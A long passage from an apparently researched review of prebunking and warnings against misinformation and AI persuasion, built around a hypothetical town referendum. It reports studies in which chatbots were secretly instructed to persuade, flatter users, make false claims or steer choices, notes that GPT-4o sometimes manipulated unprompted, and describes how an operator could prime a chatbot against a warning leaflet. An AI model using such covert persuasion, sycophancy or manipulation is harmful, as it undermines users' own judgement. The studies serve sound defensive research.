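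Some of this extra suspicion may have been reasonable. One of the "fair" posts said that the oil company Exxon learned in the 1950s what fossil fuels would do to the planet and then paid for media stories to distract from it. Biddlestone and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a conspiracy theory, even if it is true. They also cite research in which inoculation helped people detect implausible new conspiracy theories but not plausible ones. The Tarnbridge chatbot's story about frightened political scientists is fairly plausible, since people sometimes lose jobs over their opinions.

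### A map of persuasion in fact-checked claims

Designers usually choose which techniques a prebunk will teach. Guo and colleagues wanted to base that choice on data, so they analysed 214,646 claims that 236 organisations had fact-checked between January 2019 and April 2024, in 51 languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed up to five persuasion tactics in each claim. Two researchers then sorted about 28,000 different tactics into 48 strategies and placed most of those strategies in 13 groups.

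Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of claims. About 34% distorted information, 30% appealed to fear, and 21% used *social proof*, meaning an appeal to what other people think or do. In each of the 15 most common languages, conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear. They appeared with social proof less often than expected by chance. The Tarnbridge answer, which claims both a suppressed truth and a hidden crowd of supporters, may therefore be less typical of misinformation than it seems.

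The map shows which strategies are common in claims that fact-checkers examine, most of which are false. To tell whether a strategy is a sign of falsehood, one would also need to know how often it appears in true claims, and only 4.3% of the claims in the map were rated true. For example, 65% of the fact-checked claims appeal to authority, but so does a doctor's accurate advice. Someone who began to distrust authority because of that figure would become more suspicious without getting better at judging claims.

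Guo and colleagues dealt with this by adding a reminder that a persuasion strategy describes how someone communicates a claim and doesn't make the claim false. Their full briefing also described the 13 groups, how common each one is, and which tend to appear together.

### Large gains for language models

The first test of the briefing used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to simulate 50 American adults rating how believable claims were from 1 to 7. There were 240 false claims written by GPT-4o and 40 true ones. All were about events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023. Discernment was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

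The gap between average belief in true claims and in false claims was 0.77 points without a briefing and 2.06 with the full briefing. Belief in true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, and belief in false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. A gap between averages can be misleading, so the researchers also calculated the chance that the model would rate a random true claim above a random false one, which rose from 68% to 81%.

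They repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later gave people the same kinds of briefing. The table shows the gap in each case. The models' figures compare all the true claims with only those false claims about which the models reported having no facts, while the people's figures cover every claim they rated.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
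| None | 0.28 | 0.88 | 2.05 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.24 | 1.16 | 2.17 |
| Reminder only | 0.41 | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| Strategies only | 1.30 | 0.44 | 2.15 |
| Strategies and reminder | 1.66 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

Gemini's results are the best evidence for the reminder. The lesson on the strategies alone made its judgement worse, lowering its belief score for true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and leaving its score for false ones at 4.38. With the reminder added, its score for true claims rose to 5.40 and its score for false ones fell to 3.44.

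These gains probably overstate how well the briefing would work elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote the false claims under five sets of instructions, four of which included a list of persuasion strategies. Those four produced 192 of the 240 false claims, so the briefing mostly taught the models to spot strategies that the researchers had given GPT-4o. The true claims were often very dry, such as the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum or the number of police agencies behind a set of crime statistics. A model could therefore do well by treating persuasive claims as false and dull ones as true, with or without the reminder. A chatbot that recited accurate but misleading figures in a flat tone might go undetected.

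Guo and colleagues also tested whether the same knowledge would help an attacker. They used the full set of 2,000 false claims from which they had drawn the 240, some of which GPT-4o had written with guidance from the map. Among 100 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the guidance raised average believability from 2.68 to as much as 2.94. The full briefing more than cancelled this increase, lowering the most believable set to 0.32 points below the level of claims written without guidance. But the test included no true claims, so general suspicion could have produced the same result. The researchers share the briefing and the attack instructions only on request, because others could misuse them.

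### A smaller effect on people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues ran the experiment with 749 American adults, following a plan they had registered in advance. Participants who learned about the strategies also practised on three claims and received feedback. Everyone then rated 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false, from the set used with the models.

The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this could be due to chance. The probability of ranking a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%. This increase was statistically significant only after the researchers removed three people who had entered through a leaked link. The trial had about 150 people in each group, but reliably detecting a benefit this modest (0.15 standard deviations) would take about 700 per group.

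People had less room to improve than the models. Their gap without any briefing was 2.05, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's on the full set of claims with the best briefing. They had lived through the events, such as the 2024 American election, while GPT-4o-mini had no information about them.

The briefing did seem to help with claims on subjects that participants said they hadn't known much about. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on these claims, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.80, and by only 0.04 on familiar ones. Guo and colleagues had planned this comparison, and the briefings' effects depended on familiarity. Their explanation is that people who can't check a claim against facts they already know have to rely more on how someone presents it.

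This result needs to be replicated, because participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, and the briefing might have affected their ratings. More people also dropped out of the groups that learned about strategies (15%, against 8% in the others), mostly while reading the briefing. Those who stayed may have been more patient, although the researchers calculate that dropout alone would not reverse the overall effect.

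The trial gives clearer evidence about suspicion. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.3 standard deviations. People who learned the strategies without the reminder were no more cynical than anyone else, so the harm that the reminder prevented in Gemini didn't appear in people. The reminder is probably still worth including, since it adds only one sentence.

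This kind of briefing could suit Tarnbridge's referendum, because few residents will know much about weighted voting or the research on it. But it took a while to read. Participants who received it typically took about 33 minutes to finish the whole study, compared with 26 for those who didn't, and they were paid $7.50. A leaflet would have to be much shorter, and Guo and colleagues warn that a shorter briefing might teach less.

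### A prebunk that leaves room for belief

A leaflet for Tarnbridge could borrow both the reminder and the accuracy prompt. After the car dealer example, it might continue:

> A pleasant name or a story about secret supporters doesn't make a plan bad, since good plans have slogans too. Noticing one of these tricks is a reason to check whether the claim is accurate. You can read the draft charter at the library to see who could vote under the plan.

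The last sentence tells residents where to go with their doubts, which matters if the aim is for them to believe accurate sources as well as reject misleading ones. Nobody has tested this combination against extreme views presented as forbidden truths.

To test whether the leaflet improves judgement, the town could ask residents to judge an equal number of true and false statements about the plan, with persuasive and plain versions of each. For example, a plain false statement might misreport last year's turnout, while a persuasive true one might say that a nurse who has worked nights at the clinic for four years would lose her vote. If residents who read the leaflet reject more of the false statements and no more of the true ones, their judgement has improved. The true statements should include some from honest supporters of the plan, since residents who dismiss everything that side says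 have only become more partisan.

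## How fast the effect fades and what renews it

A leaflet might sharpen residents' judgement on the day they read it but not help them when they vote three months later. Most trials of prebunking test people within minutes or days. Lewandowsky and Yesilada, for example, did not measure how long their animation protected people from extremist videos. The best evidence on durability comes from prebunks about climate change, fake news and emotional language, which are quite different from heritage-weighted voting.

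### Five experiments over a month

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 Americans. The first used a text about a petition that falsely suggests climate scientists disagree about global warming. The second used *Bad News*, and the other three used the video on emotional language from the YouTube trial. Depending on the experiment, participants estimated how many climate scientists accept human-caused warming, rated the reliability of misleading posts, or tried to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones.

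About nine days after the prebunk, some participants also received a *booster*, a reminder or exercise meant to renew the effect. The table shows the differences between people who had a prebunk and a control group, in standard deviations.

| Prebunk | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
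| *Bad News* game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| 30-second video (last experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The climate text still had 38% of its initial effect after 29 days. Maertens and colleagues suggest that specific facts are easier to remember than general techniques. But people were tested on how far scientists agree, which the text had told them, so they may only have had to remember a number. Still, the result favours putting simple facts about the charter in Tarnbridge's prebunk. A resident may forget what a secret-consensus claim is but remember that newcomers would lose the vote.

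The game's effect faded quickly, but the experiment ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it could have missed a small remaining effect. Harjani and colleagues expect longer, more engaging prebunks to have more lasting effects.

Most of the loss came early, as in ordinary forgetting. McGuire thought that protection against new arguments might grow over the first few days. These experiments found no such growth, but unlike McGuire's, they did not attack people's beliefs with new arguments.

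Many participants dropped out. The text experiment lost 24% of the people due for a test after ten days and 48% of those due after thirty. The game experiment lost 33% and 47%. Dropout ranged from 24% to 40% in the first two video experiments and reached 60% in the last. Dropout was similar across groups, so the comparisons are probably fair for the people who stayed. However, people who lose interest may forget faster.

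Dropout may also make the last video's effect look more durable than it was. The immediate figure comes from all 5,703 people tested that day, but the later one comes only from the 2,220 who finished. If the finishers had learned more at first than those who dropped out, they also lost more than the table suggests.

### Memory and motivation

Maertens and colleagues compared three models of why the effect fades. In the motivation model, a prebunk works because people feel they could be misled, and it stops working when the feeling passes. In the memory model, people lose their protection as they forget the lesson. In the third model, which combines the two, this feeling makes people pay attention and learn, and how well they remember the lesson determines how long it protects them.

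The researchers tested these models by quizzing participants on the prebunk's content and asking how motivated they were to resist misinformation. Memory consistently predicted resistance better than motivation did, which fits the combined model. But careful people might both remember more and judge better, so this doesn't prove that remembering the lesson protects them.

The last experiment is more informative because the researchers randomly assigned the boosters. One group watched the original video again. Another saw a memory booster, which repeated the explanation without the warning. A third saw a threat booster, which used emotional music to warn people about manipulation but didn't explain how it works. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations with the memory booster, 0.26 with the threat booster, 0.25 with the repeated video and 0.23 with no booster.

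A bare warning therefore seems to add little. But the threat booster didn't make people feel more motivated either, so the experiment can't show what would happen if one did.

The results for memory also don't fully fit the theory. Watching the original video again improved people's quiz scores at least as much as the memory booster did, yet it hardly improved their judgement of posts. A shorter version of *Bad News* helped players remember the lesson but had no reliable effect on how they rated misleading posts. Repeating the climate text raised its effect from 0.28 to 0.48, but that difference could be due to chance. Boosters clearly help people remember a prebunk, but there is less evidence that they restore its protection.

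According to the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought it unfair to call a month "long-term" or to compare such short-lived effects with vaccination. The researchers kept the word "inoculation" but added a warning that the protection is weaker than a vaccine's and wears off sooner. The University of Oxford still likened the boosters to medical ones when it announced the results.

### Tests that work as boosters

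The video's effect lasted 29 days in the last experiment but became unreliable within two weeks in an earlier one. Everyone in the last experiment had rated a set of posts just after the video, while each person in the earlier one took only one test. Rating the posts may have given people practice that helped them remember the lesson.

In *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prebunk lasts longer when people take a test straight afterwards. They ran two experiments, with 503 and 673 participants. Among people tested straight after a video, the prebunk had an effect of 0.42 standard deviations 48 hours later. Among those whose only test came after 48 hours, the effect was 0.01. A game produced a similar pattern. Capewell and colleagues conclude that people have to rehearse and apply a lesson for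 it to last.

This is a serious problem for advertising, because people who see a prebunk on YouTube don't take a test afterwards. The YouTube trial found a small gain within 24 hours, and the Instagram trial found a large one after five months, but self-selection may account for part of both. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* says that prebunks work for at least a week, which may be too optimistic for people who only watch a video.

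Regular testing can make the effect last longer. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) found that *Bad News* players kept their resistance for three months when they took repeated tests. Without those tests, the effect was no longer reliable after two months.

Researchers can measure decay without this problem by testing each person only once. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, did this with *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about vaccine misinformation, testing each player on a random day in the following month. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations over the first ten days, then 0.28 and 0.31 over the next two ten-day periods, and those two later effects could have been due to chance. For people who played again on about the tenth day, the effects in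 the later periods were 0.43 and 1.13. The 1.13 figure is probably too high, since few people took a test that late and the plausible range runs from 0.34 to 1.93.

### PERIL's follow-up tests

PERIL tested its video on Holocaust denial three times, which gives the longest follow-up here for a prebunk against a form of hatred. The table shows how many people recognised manufactured doubt in a post unrelated to Jews.

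| When | Watched the video | Did not watch it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 72% | 43% | 29 |
| About 2 weeks later | 72% | 58% | 14 |
| About 4½ weeks later | 75% | 63% | 12 |

The gap more than halved because people who had never seen the video improved by 20 points, while the viewers didn't get worse.

The gap also closed more slowly as time went on. If it had a constant half-life, the fall from 29 to 14 points in two weeks would make that half-life

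14 × ln 2 ÷ ln(29 ÷ 14) ≈ 13.3 days

After four and a half weeks, or 31.5 days, the gap would then be

29 × 0.5^(31.5 ÷ 13.3) ≈ 5.6 points

The actual gap was 12 points, about twice as large. PERIL describes the effect as levelling off and suggests occasional boosters could extend it.

Repeated testing may have affected both groups. People who hadn't watched the video could have learned from the first test what manufactured doubt was and what sort of answer the researchers wanted, then done better the next time. The same test let viewers rehearse the lesson, which is what kept the effect from fading in the experiments by Capewell and colleagues. Without that rehearsal, the viewers' score might have dropped. So the 12-point gap could be smaller or larger than the one the town would find if it showed residents a video once and didn't test them until a month later.

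Dropout could also have raised both groups' scores if less attentive people stopped taking part. PERIL's summary doesn't report how many of the original 2,394 participants returned.

By the last test, 57% of viewers could no longer recall the video, yet they still recognised the technique more often than people who hadn't seen it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the memory model, because someone can remember what manufactured doubt is and forget where they learned it. The 20-second version with an AI presenter worked well at first, but its effect didn't last as well.

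### How long an AI's influence lasts

People's views also drift back after a persuasive conversation with an AI. In the 2025 British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The climate text had kept almost the same share of its effect after 29 days.

More of the effect lasted in a later experiment, although the follow-up came after three weeks instead of a month. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the assistant was instructed to present social media favourably, it moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained at the follow-up.

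If the effects of a prebunk and a chatbot conversation fade at similar rates, their timing matters a great deal. Suppose a resident reads the town's leaflet four weeks before the referendum. If they talk to the chatbot the next day, the leaflet's effect is at its strongest, and much of any influence the chatbot still has will fade before the vote. A conversation on the last evening is worse for the town, because the leaflet's effect has been fading for four weeks and the chatbot's influence will still be fresh when the resident votes.

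### What a booster schedule would take

Suppose the campaign lasts 90 days and the town sends a prebunk on the first day and a booster every ten days after that, making nine rounds. At the YouTube trial's price of five cents a view, reaching all 10,000 residents in all nine rounds would cost $4,500.

Getting their attention is harder. In the YouTube trial, 18% of the people who received the advert watched at least 30 seconds. If a new random 18% of residents watched each round, 83% would see the lesson at least once, but only 18% would have seen it in the past ten days. If the same 18% watched every time, the other 82% would never see it.

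A permanent national campaign would cost far more. Maertens and colleagues mention German prebunking videos with more than 42 million views. At five cents a view, one round of that size would cost about $2.1 million, and 36 rounds a year about $76 million.

No experiment here tested such a schedule. Apart from the regular tests given to *Bad News* players, the experiments used a single booster and followed people for about a month. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers predict that more than five boosters would make the effect last many months. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, suggests that repetition and regular testing might have to continue indefinitely.

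Prebunking is easier to schedule for a town with a fixed referendum date. The town could send the full prebunk when the campaign starts, one booster about ten days later, and another just before postal ballots arrive. Stopping at three rounds would also give residents less reason to complain that the town hall is lecturing them.

The booster should make people recall the lesson, since a bare warning did so little. One side of a postcard might read:

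> Our leaflet described a car dealer who said brakes were a waste of money. The dealer used three tricks to make this sound sensible. Can you remember them before you turn over?

The other side would give the answers and repeat the main fact about the plan:

> The dealer called driving without brakes "momentum-preserving motoring", said the industry had banned the truth, and claimed that mechanics secretly agreed. The plan on our ballot also has a pleasant name, but it would stop newcomers from voting in town elections.

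Residents could also remind one another, but the *Bad Vaxx* experiment suggests the town shouldn't rely on this. Players wrote short messages to protect other people, but these had no reliable effect on readers. When those readers wrote their own messages, they included little of the game's content beyond general advice such as checking sources.

### A chatbot that repeats its argument

If a resident already uses the chatbot every day, it can deliver reminders without having to attract the resident's attention each time. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they used AI daily. In the paper's experiment, people felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful over successive sessions.

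But more chances to persuade people don't guarantee a larger effect. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The assistant used the same two models as the social media test. These covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

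Part of the reason was that the assistant had few chances to make the argument. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. The argument also had little effect when it came up, perhaps because the assistant typically gave it only a few sentences. Velez and colleagues estimate that it moved the people it reached by about 0.07 standard deviations, still far less than the open conversation did. People whose usual conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but it didn't persuade them more.

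Even this restrained approach made people in the group somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. These reactions would probably be stronger if an operator made the assistant argue more often.

The assistant had to wait for a suitable subject, but a resident who resents the newcomers might bring them up every evening and want a long answer. Each conversation could then act as a booster for the chatbot's argument. *Talk2AI* (2026) used a design closer to this, with 770 Italians discussing the same topic in four weekly conversations with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large. Its data could help show whether the effects of full conversations accumulate, though its topics were climate change, health misinformation and math anxiety.

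## Warnings and prebunks tested against AI persuasion

Few researchers have tested whether a prebunking lesson works against a chatbot, and boosters are only worth sending if it does. Most of their studies warned people that an AI may be biased or trying to persuade them (a *source warning*). One small trial compared a lesson in manipulation techniques with alerts during the conversation.

### Warnings that weakened persuasion

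The most encouraging result is from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a source warning of under 60 words. This group learned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt a model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may then emphasise one side of an issue.

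In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the warning reduced the change by 3.23 points, which was just short of statistical significance. The reduction was similar (3.50 points) in another group that also learned which side the chatbot would take. A town may therefore not need to know what a chatbot will argue before warning people about it.

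Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. They calculated the percentage reduction for each topic and pooled the results. When they instead pooled the reductions in points, the average was 2.06. People without a warning had moved by an average of 8.42 points, so that would be a cut of about a quarter. The true benefit could therefore be well below half, but a quarter isn't a better estimate than 48%, because the two averages weight the topics differently and the 8.42 is very uncertain.

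People's general trust in AI hardly changed. The warning contained no refuted example, but it named the trick behind paltering, which is the selective use of facts.

One of the 15 questions, whether growing racial and ethnic diversity makes the United States a worse place to live, was fairly close to the dispute in Tarnbridge. But only about 80 people discussed each question, split between three groups, which is too few to tell whether the warning worked on this question. Orchinik and Rand also caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories.

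### The same defence can protect mistakes

A source warning can also make people resist a chatbot that is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 in December 2025 and January 2026 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to make anything up.

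Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this source warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggesting he sympathised with that party. Democrats saw a genuine photograph of Altman with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw a genuine one of him with Nancy Pelosi.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, which is 28% less. With that warning, 22.1% of people completely gave up the misconception, compared with 34.4% without one. The effect didn't differ reliably between Democrats and Republicans.

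DiGiuseppe and Robison then had a language model, GPT-5 mini, compare the conversation transcripts. People who had seen the stronger warning wrote and argued more but weren't more dismissive, so the warning seems to have made them defend their view rather than ignore the chatbot.

In this case the view was one that most economists reject. Supporters of heritage-weighted voting could use the same method, for instance by telling the old families that AI companies look down on small towns. Those families might then be less likely to believe an honest chatbot's explanation of what the charter would do. Neither study compared an honest chatbot with a misleading one on the same topic, so neither shows that a warning improves discernment.

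A vaguer notice had no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. People read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and should be treated as helpful tools, not as the last word. Orchinik and Rand's warning was also general, but it mentioned that someone can prompt an AI to manipulate people. That detail may explain the different results, since a tool that somebody is using against you is more of a threat than a flawed one. The studies also differ in their topics and instructions, so this is only a guess.

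### Warnings that only changed opinions of the AI

Lowering people's trust in AI doesn't necessarily keep it from misleading them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Before reading a misleading article written by AI, some participants received an inoculation meant to make them trust AI-generated information less. The inoculation lowered their trust, but the article still influenced their reasoning. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading didn't help either.

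The article also influenced people regardless of whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. This may explain why the source warning failed, because discrediting an author is unlikely to help if readers weren't relying on the author's reputation. Debunking the article's content reduced its influence, but only debunking and inoculation together removed it entirely. Tarnbridge could combine them by following its first leaflet with corrections of the claims residents report hearing, though this would miss claims that nobody reported.

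Warnings about flattery had a similar problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner only identified the chatbot as AI. Another warned that it might agree with people even when they were wrong, and a third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

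The first banner made no measurable difference. The two banners about flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and made them less likely to want to use it again. But these banners did not reliably reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or make them more willing to repair the conflict.

The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues does not rule out a small benefit. The flattery warnings could have reduced people's sense of being right by as much as 0.20 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. They also cite Marvel and Ju, who found that warning labels did not stop flattering AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

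The table compares the four studies' main results.

| Study | What people learned | Trust in AI | The AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Someone may have told the AI to persuade | No reliable change | Fell by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI favours the other party | Fell | Fell by 28% |
| Spearing and colleagues | AI-generated information deserves less trust | Fell | No reliable change |
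| Ibrahim and colleagues | The AI may flatter | Fell | No reliable change |

The warning with the largest effect on persuasion was the only one that didn't reliably reduce trust in chatbots, so a town testing these warnings for a leaflet would have ranked them inaccurately if it had only asked residents whether they trusted chatbots.

### Why arguing back may matter

The warnings may have worked in those two studies because the chatbot mostly challenged participants' opinions, which gave them something to argue against. The flattering chatbot agreed with its users, so they had nothing to argue against, and Spearing's participants read an article they couldn't reply to.

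People seem to argue less with an AI than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always tried to move them towards the opposite opinion. Some knew they were talking to a chatbot, while others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who knew it was a chatbot argued less and were persuaded more.

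In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade it. Not arguing back is a sensible way to save effort, but people also test arguments by arguing back. Inoculation theory relies on them doing so, and Braddock's inoculated readers argued back more.

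If this explanation is right, a source warning would be most helpful for residents who oppose heritage-weighted voting and argue with a chatbot about it. It would be least helpful for residents who resent the newcomers and whose chatbot agrees with them, though a town has most reason to worry about this group. Nobody has tested this by giving the same warning to people whose chatbot agrees with them and people whose chatbot doesn't.

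A short warning for Tarnbridge might nevertheless encourage both groups to argue:

> Someone can set up a chatbot to persuade you for or against the town plan, and it may give you only the facts that suit its side. If you ask a chatbot about the plan, you can argue back to see how well it answers, even if it doesn't change its position. If it agrees with everything you say, you can ask it for the best case against you.

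### A lesson in techniques compared with live alerts

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these trials to teach techniques before a live conversation. Its 150 participants, in five groups of 30, planned a trip to Paris and then researched a presentation about social media. GPT-4o wrote the chatbot's side of both conversations. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained manipulation, such as flattery, false claims to have human memories, or a slanted comparison of two products. After each of these, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

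Two groups read a briefing on types of manipulation before they started, and one of them also wrote an example. This is close to a technique-based prebunk. Two other groups had no briefing but saw a cartoon dog beside the chat, which barked when a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, detected manipulation. The dog named the suspected technique and asked the user to think again. One of these groups could dismiss the alert, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

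| Preparation or help | Manipulative suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert made a statistically reliable difference. In a choice between two Paris hotels, the chatbot promoted the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of people who saw the dismissible alerts.

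The briefings lowered the figure by about 12 percentage points. That would be a useful effect, but 30 people per group is too few to confirm it or rule it out. The gap between live alerts and briefings was only about six points, which is too small for this trial to show that alerts work better.

The results show more clearly that people rarely notice manipulation in a conversation. Participants could click a flag beside any suspicious message, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Those who had just read the briefing flagged about 10% of manipulative messages, compared with 4% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Flattery was the hardest to resist. Participants followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagged 4% of the flattering messages.

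The alerts seem to have changed what people did without making them more aware of manipulation. People who saw the alerts flagged no more messages than the control group, and afterwards they were no more likely to think the chatbot had manipulated them. Conversely, in an experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people correctly noticed that an assistant was steering their shopping but often bought the promoted product anyway.

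### The cost of interruptions

The dog barked often. In the group that could dismiss it, the detector missed an average of 1.27 of the ten planned manipulative messages and raised 4.07 alerts about other messages. That makes roughly 13 alerts in 28 messages, of which about a third were probably false alarms. (A few may have been correct, since GPT-4o sometimes manipulated people without instructions to do so.)

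Frequent alerts might make people reject good advice along with bad. The trial measured how often people followed manipulative suggestions, not honest ones, so some of the benefit could have come from suspicion of all suggestions. In ordinary use, manipulation would probably be much rarer than the trial's ten messages in 28, so a larger share of the alerts would be false.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to ignore a warning that arrived in the middle of another task, and other work showing that people stop noticing warnings they see repeatedly. They expected the alert that required a written reply to give the most protection. One explanation they offer for its weaker result is that writing used up the attention people needed to judge the chatbot's message. But they didn't measure attention, and the difference between the two kinds of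 alert could be chance.

A tool that users must choose to use avoids false alarms but protects only the people who use it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", and verification tools helped them become more sceptical. A Russian news report that appears to describe the same study, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), gives the number of participants as 477 and says that only about half of people used the fact-checking option.

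A live monitor also has to read the whole conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chats with AI sensitive or highly sensitive. They recommend running the monitor on the user's own device, although their prototype did not. They also recommend independent audits, because a system that steers people away from manipulation can also be used to influence them in other ways.

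Tarnbridge town hall would be a particularly bad provider, because residents who believe the authorities suppress support for the plan would learn that the authorities want to install software that reads their conversations about it. A library or consumer group could recommend an independent tool instead.

### From posts to conversations

These studies suggest why a lesson that works on posts may work less well in a conversation. When a trial shows people a post and asks whether it is manipulative, judging it is their only task. In a conversation, they also have to follow what the chatbot says and think of a reply. The chatbot may end with a question, and answering it is easier than going back to check an earlier claim.

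Manipulative messages also come mixed with helpful ones. Someone who has just received good directions to a museum has reason to trust the next suggestion. The Tarnbridge chatbot might correctly explain where to vote and what the ballot looks like before mentioning heritage-weighted voting.

A conversation gives people several chances to notice manipulation, which could help or harm them. Suppose a resident recognised each of five manipulative messages as reliably as PERIL's viewers recognised manufactured doubt, 72% of the time, and independently of the others. The chances of catching all five and of missing all five would be

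0.72⁵ ≈ 19%

0.28⁵ ≈ 0.2%

So about four in five residents would miss at least one trick, but almost all would catch at least one. A lesson could therefore be very effective if noticing a single trick made people doubt the rest of the conversation. But 72% is far too optimistic, because PERIL's viewers were asked about the post, while people in the AI Watchdog trial had to flag manipulation unprompted. Even after a briefing, they flagged only about one manipulative message in ten.

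A chatbot can also respond to a prebunk, which a post can't. If a resident objects that nobody can check what unnamed political scientists think, the chatbot can concede the point and move on to turnout figures. The resident has used the lesson correctly but may trust the chatbot more because it conceded. The chatbot could also present the leaflet as proof that the town hall is frightened of the plan.

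None of these trials tested a warning against a chatbot prepared to answer it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, for example, the model received the question and the participant's opinion but wasn't told about the warning. An operator who expected the town's leaflet could paste it into the chatbot's instructions.

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, suggests that defending people against AI may take longer lessons than the usual short videos. Komissarov teaches courses in which students are supposed to encounter AI errors themselves and learn when to accept an answer, check it, or ask an expert. Komissarov argues that letting students experience being fooled is more effective than telling them about AI's mistakes. Komissarov has informally observed students becoming more discerning over a course, but describes inoculation against AI distortion as untested.

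Orchinik and Rand's results count somewhat against this view, because a few sentences of plain warning reduced persuasion without participants first being fooled. But the participants talked to the chatbot right after reading the warning. A lesson that people learn from their own mistakes might last longer, and it might help with flattery, where the warning labels did not help.

### The trial nobody seems to have run

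No published trial appears to have given people a technique-based prebunk before they talked with a chatbot that argued for an extreme or conspiratorial view. Orchinik and Rand tested a warning with a persuasive chatbot, but did not include a lesson with refuted examples. Poonsiriwong and colleagues taught techniques, but their chatbot promoted hotels. Costello and colleagues used the most relevant chatbot, which argued for conspiracy theories, but they corrected people afterwards instead of preparing them (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026).

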